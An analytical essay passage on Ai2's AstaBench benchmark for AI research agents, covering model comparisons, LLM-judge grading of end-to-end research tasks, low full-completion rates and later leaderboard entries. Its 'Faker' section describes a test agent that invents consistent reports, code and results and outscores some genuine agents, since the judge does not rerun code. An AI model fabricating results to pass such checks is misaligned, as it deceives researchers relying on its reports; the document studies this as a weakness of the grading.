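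Bragg and colleagues take Asta v0's lead as evidence that tools designed for science can help considerably. Such tools did help with paper search and with review tables, where Asta Table Synthesis scored 41.7 with GPT-5-mini and the best general agent scored 32.9. But specialised design didn't help with data analysis, and it seems to have hurt performance on SUPER-Expert, where Asta v0 scored 19.4, less than half of ReAct's score with GPT-5. Asta v0 used Asta Code for that task, a choice Ai2 made after early experiments with older models. Using ReAct with GPT-5 instead would have raised Asta v0's overall score by almost two points.

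On end-to-end tasks, some of the gap comes from the models. ReAct scored 36.1 with GPT-5 and 45.7 with Claude Sonnet 4, the model that Panda used. Comparing agents with the same model therefore cuts Asta v0's lead from 33 points to 23, which is still large, but comes at about 16 times the cost.

### Did GPT-5 make specialised agents worse?

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, while Ai2 was finishing its tests. Ai2 reported in its launch post that Scholar QA, DataVoyager and Asta Code did worse with GPT-5 than with earlier models, while ReAct did much better. Bragg and colleagues suggested that OpenAI might have tuned GPT-5 for ReAct-style work, and that specialised designs could become less valuable if this trend continued.

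The data for the three agents don't support such a strong reading:

| Agent | Score with GPT-5 | Best score with an earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| Asta Scholar QA | 85.9 ± 1.6 | 87.7 ± 1.4 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Asta DataVoyager | 29.6 ± 4.9 | 31.1 ± 5.0 (o3) |
| Asta Code | 13.5 ± 9.4 | 16.3 ± 9.4 (GPT-4.1) |

All three differences could easily be due to chance. The comparison is also biased against GPT-5, because it uses the best of several earlier models, and the top score among several tends to be partly luck. GPT-5 did better than Claude Sonnet 4 in DataVoyager and better than GPT-4o in Asta Code. A fourth specialised agent, Asta Table Synthesis, got its highest score with GPT-5. Overall, GPT-5 brought these agents no clear benefit and sometimes cost much more. Scholar QA cost $1.10 per report with GPT-5 and $0.13 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

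Results from Smolagents Coder, a general agent, are better evidence that GPT-5's performance depends on the workflow. On SUPER-Expert, GPT-5 scored 3.6 ± 4.8 in Smolagents Coder and 41.1 ± 12.9 in ReAct, a gap far too big to be chance. On E2E-Bench, it did better in Smolagents Coder, scoring 62.8 ± 9.8 against 30.0 ± 11.9 in ReAct, so which workflow suits GPT-5 seems to depend on the task. The E2E-Bench result would be hard to explain if OpenAI had simply tuned GPT-5 for ReAct.

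ReAct's overall score rose from 39.4 with o3 to 44.0 with GPT-5. Most of the increase came from four benchmarks: ScholarQA-CS2, SUPER-Expert, LitQA2-FullText-Search and E2E-Bench-Hard.

### Open-weight models and newer results

The best agent with an open-weight model in 2025 was Smolagents Coder with Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which scored 11.1 overall. Llama 4 Scout, a fairly small model, was the only open-weight model that Ai2 ran in its general agents. Its low score can't establish how far behind open-weight models were as a group, though the launch post concluded that "even the best open-weight LLMs lag far behind their closed competitors".

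That gap is out of date. In the SAIL team's October 2026 comparison, GLM-5.2 beat the 2025 scores of ReAct with GPT-5 on at least six benchmarks. The comparison included no closed models from 2026, so the size of the current gap is unclear.

The newest published overall scores appear to be those in the October 2025 paper, although the leaderboard still accepts entries. The website's code, Ai2's *AstaBench Leaderboard*, reads the results from a public dataset, where anyone can check for new ones.

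The most recent documented leaderboard score is from September 2026 and covers only E2E-Bench-Hard. In *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that their research agent, built at Zhejiang University, scored 81.6 with a DeepSeek model at $15.21 per problem. Asta Panda had scored 68.2 at $14.49 per problem in 2025. E2E-Bench-Hard makes up an eighth of the overall score, so that 13-point improvement would add less than two points overall.

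The Qiushi entry also shows that a reported cost can be hard to verify. The team ran the agent through its own web interface, so Inspect could not log the model calls. They copied the token totals from screenshots, where the software had rounded them to thousands or millions. The agent used about 34 million tokens and almost ten hours per problem. Rounding probably changes the cost very little, but the leaderboard has no independent record of usage to check it against.

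AstaBench's software has also changed since the 2025 tests. Version 0.5.3 lets developers run an agent with one version of Inspect and grade its answers in a separate, fixed environment, so updating the agent's software doesn't have to change the grading. Anyone comparing an old entry with a new one should still check the version numbers first.

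## End-to-end research tasks and claims about AI scientists

Most of Asta v0's lead over ReAct comes from E2E-Bench and E2E-Bench-Hard, which make up a quarter of AstaBench's overall score. In both, the agent carries out a small research project on language processing, from writing the code to reporting the results. They are AstaBench's most direct test of an "AI scientist", an agent that does research on its own.

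### Where the research ideas come from

To build E2E-Bench, Ai2 started with 288 papers published since 2021, each with at least 100 citations, from the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main ones in language processing. The idea generator in Asta CodeScientist, one of Ai2's research agents, picked two papers at random and had a language model propose up to five ideas that combined them. It repeated this until it had about 400 ideas, which software then simplified, filtered and ranked. Human experts reviewed the top ideas, discarded those that couldn't work and repaired others with small edits. The best 50 became the benchmark.

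The ideas for E2E-Bench-Hard came from a different generator, HypER, which started from a highly cited paper, identified a research trend, and used excerpts from related papers to refine an idea. Experts reviewed these ideas too, but Ai2 did not simplify them, which is the main reason they are harder.

One E2E-Bench task is about recognising emotions in conversations. An existing model links each utterance to certain earlier ones, based on who spoke and when. The agent has to add links between utterances with similar content and test whether the model improves. The instructions specify the dataset, a sample of 20 conversations, the similarity threshold, the maximum number of new links, the two baselines and the performance measure. The agent still has to write working code but has few scientific decisions left to make.

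In a sample task from E2E-Bench-Hard, the agent must test whether two ways of prompting a language model work better together than separately. It runs a tiny trial and then a pilot on 50 questions. It may not run the full experiment until a person has checked the pilot. Nobody does this during the test, so an agent that follows the instructions stops after the pilot. With 50 questions, an accuracy of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±14 percentage points. An agent could therefore follow every instruction and still have too little data to detect a modest effect.

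At the end, the agent submits a report, its code, a log of its work, and any other outputs, such as datasets and results. The log doesn't count towards the score.

### How the judge grades one rubric item

Each task has a rubric of yes-or-no items, such as whether the agent used the right dataset. Software generated the rubrics, and people checked and corrected them. For each item, an LLM judge examines the report, the code and the other outputs separately, and decides whether each shows that the agent met the item, shows that it didn't, or gives no evidence. The agent gets credit for the item if at least one of the three shows success and none shows failure.

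Suppose an item asks whether the agent tested a particular baseline in the emotion task:

| Report | Code | Other outputs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the baseline's score | Runs the baseline | Contain its results | Yes |
| Gives the baseline's score | Clearly leaves the baseline out | No evidence | No |
| No evidence | Runs the baseline | Contain its results | Yes |
| Gives the baseline's score | No evidence | No evidence | Yes |

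Bragg and colleagues found that for 16% of items, the report suggested success but the code or other outputs contradicted it. A judge that read only the reports would have given credit for 60% of items, compared with about 48% when the code and other outputs were also checked. For another 16% of items, the code alone was inconclusive, but the agent received credit based on the other evidence.

A person who spot-checked 50 graded items agreed with 92% of the verdicts. With such a small sample, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 81% to 97%. The errors that Bragg and colleagues describe favoured the agents. In some, the report mentioned a step only vaguely, and in others the code existed but missed an important part of the idea.

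### Most of the steps, almost none of the projects

The step score is the average share of rubric items that an agent met. The full completion rate is the share of tasks on which an agent met every item, and Bragg and colleagues report this rate for only three agents.

| Agent | E2E-Bench step score | Cost per problem | E2E-Bench-Hard step score | Cost per problem | Full completion (E2E-Bench / Hard) |
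|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asta Panda (Claude Sonnet 4) | 70.5 ± 6.2 | $10.64 | 68.2 ± 4.4 | $14.49 | 0% / 3% |
| Asta CodeScientist (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 65.3 ± 7.1 | $2.76 | 64.5 ± 5.5 | $3.55 | 5% / 3% |
| Smolagents Coder (GPT-5) | 62.8 ± 9.8 | $0.21 | 30.3 ± 10.5 | $0.23 | – |
| ReAct (Claude Sonnet 4) | 52.5 ± 6.8 | $0.75 | 38.9 ± 6.9 | $0.84 | – |
| Faker (GPT-4.1) | 39.2 ± 6.9 | $0.03 | 25.4 ± 4.5 | $0.03 | 0% / 0% |
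| ReAct (GPT-5) | 30.0 ± 11.9 | $0.40 | 42.1 ± 11.4 | $0.58 | – |

Panda runs code for each step of its plan and tries again if the step fails. After too many failures, it makes a new plan. CodeScientist builds its experiments using prepared code blocks for common jobs, such as prompting a language model. The two agents' scores are too close to rank them. On E2E-Bench, Smolagents Coder scores close to both for a small fraction of the price, but its score halves on the harder tasks.

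The completion rates are much lower. Each benchmark has 40 tasks, so 5% is two completed projects and 3% is one. Bragg and colleagues explain this by compounding. If an agent succeeds at each step with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes all *n* of them with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent with a 70% chance of success at each step would complete a ten-step project about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). To finish half of its ten-step projects, it would need a 93% chance of success at each step.

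Grading errors compound too. If the judge wrongly failed 3% of the items an agent had met, a flawless project with 12 items would miss full marks about 30% of the time. The completion rate is therefore a harsh measure, and even a perfect agent might not reach 100%.

### The agent that made everything up

Ai2 built Faker to test the grading. It does no research and instead prompts GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, to invent a report, code and results that look like those of a successful project. Faker scored 39.2 on E2E-Bench for less than three cents per problem. ReAct with GPT-5 scored 30.0, although the two confidence intervals overlap.

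Comparing agents that use the same model is even less flattering. Panda with GPT-4.1 did the work and scored 36.6 on E2E-Bench, at $7.61 per problem. That is slightly less than Faker got for inventing everything, at nearly 300 times the cost. (On E2E-Bench-Hard, Panda with GPT-4.1 did beat Faker, by 39.3 to 25.4.)

Faker can do this because the three-way check tests for contradictions, and a language model can invent a report, code and data that agree with one another. The grading procedure that Bragg and colleagues describe doesn't include rerunning the code. An agent can therefore get a step score of 39 on E2E-Bench, or 25 on E2E-Bench-Hard, without doing any research. Panda's 70.5 is only about halfway between Faker's score and 100. A newer model might well fake research more convincingly than GPT-4.1, which would raise Faker's score.

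Faker's result doesn't show that Panda invented its findings. It also doesn't show that ReAct with GPT-5 is worse at research than an agent that does none, because an agent that tries to run an experiment and fails to produce results can easily score less than one that writes plausible files. ReAct's wide confidence interval implies that its scores had a standard deviation of about 38 points across tasks, so it probably got almost nothing on many tasks and did well on others.

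Faker completed no task, and Panda completed none on E2E-Bench, so full completion can't distinguish real work from invention on that benchmark.

### Newer scores on the harder tasks

The table shows part of the E2E-Bench-Hard leaderboard on 4 September 2026. The snapshot comes from Li and colleagues, who built the top agent, Qiushi Engine. The ReAct entries use Ai2's customised version of ReAct.

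| Agent | Step score | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Qiushi Engine (DeepSeek V4 Pro preview) | 81.6 | $15.21 |
| ReAct (Claude Opus 4.7) | 65.5 | $11.45 |
| ReAct (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 62.2 | $5.56 |
| Asta Panda (Claude Sonnet 4) | 56.5 | $14.49 |
| Asta CodeScientist (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 55.8 | $3.55 |
| ReAct (GPT-5.5) | 38.8 | $1.97 |
| ReAct (GPT-5) | 38.2 | $0.58 |

Panda's score is 12 points lower than in the 2025 paper and CodeScientist's is 9 points lower, but each agent's cost is exactly the same as before. Ai2 most likely regraded the old outputs with a stricter judge. Li and colleagues say that every entry now has the same judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Under that judge, Qiushi leads Panda by 25 points, about twice its lead over Panda's 2025 score.

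ReAct with recent Claude models now scores higher than both of Ai2's specialised research agents, but GPT-5.5 does barely better than GPT-5. The judge is also a Claude model and may score Claude output more favourably, which could explain part of the gap between the Claude and GPT entries.

Qiushi met 416 of 507 rubric items but completed only four of the 40 tasks. This is roughly what the compounding formula predicts: tasks had 12.7 items on average, and 0.82 to the power of 12.7 is about 8%, or three tasks. Qiushi most often lost credit for leaving out repeated runs or statistical tests, which it did in 16 tasks. In eight, it left out analyses such as ablations, which remove one part of a method to see what that part contributes. Failures also came in clusters. For example, the agent failed six items in one task because it couldn't get two older models the task required, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2.

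Some results show how little the rubric depends on what an experiment finds. Qiushi got full marks for a project whose main model barely worked, with F1 scores between 0.000 and 0.066 out of 1. It had run the required comparisons and reported the problem openly. That is a sensible way to treat honest negative results, but it means a perfect score can go to a project that discovered very little. In another task, the instructions misdescribed an existing fact-checking tool. The agent noticed and built something closer to the real tool, but the judge gave it no credit for that item, probably because its version didn't match the instructions.

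Time limits and hardware can also affect scores a great deal. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026) tested three versions of a model on E2E-Bench-Hard with no graphics processor and a two-hour limit, whereas Qiushi took almost ten hours per task on average. The three versions scored between 5.3% and 6.7%. The best version delivered a report in 76% of runs, compared with 50% for the weakest. This accounts for its whole advantage, because its average score per delivered report was slightly lower than the weakest version's.

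### How far Ai2's verdict reaches

Bragg and colleagues conclude that AI "remains far from solving the challenge of science research assistance". They point to low overall scores, a top score of 34 in data analysis, and the near-zero rates of full completion.

"Assistance" is an odd word for what full completion measures, because a researcher who can check an agent's work and fill in the gaps may get a lot out of one that does 70% of the steps. The low completion rates are evidence against claims that agents can work alone as AI scientists, but much weaker evidence about how useful they are as assistants.

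The tasks also leave out much of what a scientist does. The AstaBench paper says that E2E-Bench's detailed instructions "only weakly test the ideation and planning steps", although Ai2 calls the benchmark the "decathlon" of AI-assisted research. The standard tools for these tasks don't include literature search, and every project is a software experiment in AI. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether an agent has good ideas or would be useful in a chemistry laboratory.

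In *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) survey evaluations of automated research and sort them into five levels by the strength of the claims they can support. They put AstaBench's end-to-end tasks at the third level because those tasks check the steps of the research. They leave the fifth level, scientific contribution, for future evaluations.

Another limitation is that Ai2 produced the E2E-Bench ideas with the generator from CodeScientist, an agent it then tested on them. This gave CodeScientist no obvious advantage, since it scored about the same on the HypER tasks. But in both benchmarks, a language model proposed the ideas and experts judged them feasible, so they may not resemble the questions researchers would choose themselves.

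The paper's abstract names two outside systems, AI Scientist and AIGS, as examples of agents that need rigorous evaluation. Neither appears in the paper's list of tested agents or in its results. The only specialised agents tested on the end-to-end tasks were Ai2's own, so the paper's verdict isn't based on any test of the best-known "AI scientist". AI Scientist's developers have since published *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (*Nature*, 2026), which is cited in another benchmark paper, *ASI-Bench* (2026).

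### Does the verdict still hold?

Evidence from outside AstaBench points to both fast progress and frequent failure. Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark led by Stanford researchers, has 70 tasks that scientists drew from their own work in fields from neuroscience to astronomy. At its release in August 2026, the best agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, solved 30.0% of them, and the runner-up solved 22.4%. The older Claude Opus 4.8 solved 10.5%. Automatic tests check the agent's finished work, so these figures are closer to AstaBench's full completion rate than to its step score. The organisers chose the tasks from 920 proposals and turned down those that leading agents could already solve easily, which keeps the scores low by design.

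Ai2's verdict still holds for completing a whole experimental project without help, which Qiushi failed to do nine times out of ten. It is a less reliable guide to how much of a project an agent can do, since Qiushi met 82% of the rubric items, although an agent can earn some of that credit with invented files. Neither benchmark measures AI's overall contribution to science.

Errors compound less when they are easy to detect. Terminal-Bench-Science includes three tasks in formal mathematics, where software can check every step of a proof. If a step is wrong, the agent can find out at once and try again. Experiments provide such feedback only sometimes. A program that crashes is an obvious failure, and Qiushi spent about 18% of its recorded stages on repairs. But a missing repeat run produces no error message, and Qiushi most often missed repeat runs and statistics.

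It seems plausible that agents would finish many more projects like AstaBench's, where someone has already written down what a good project must include, if developers added checks for such omissions. It is less clear how this would work in original research, where the agent would also have to decide which checks are needed.
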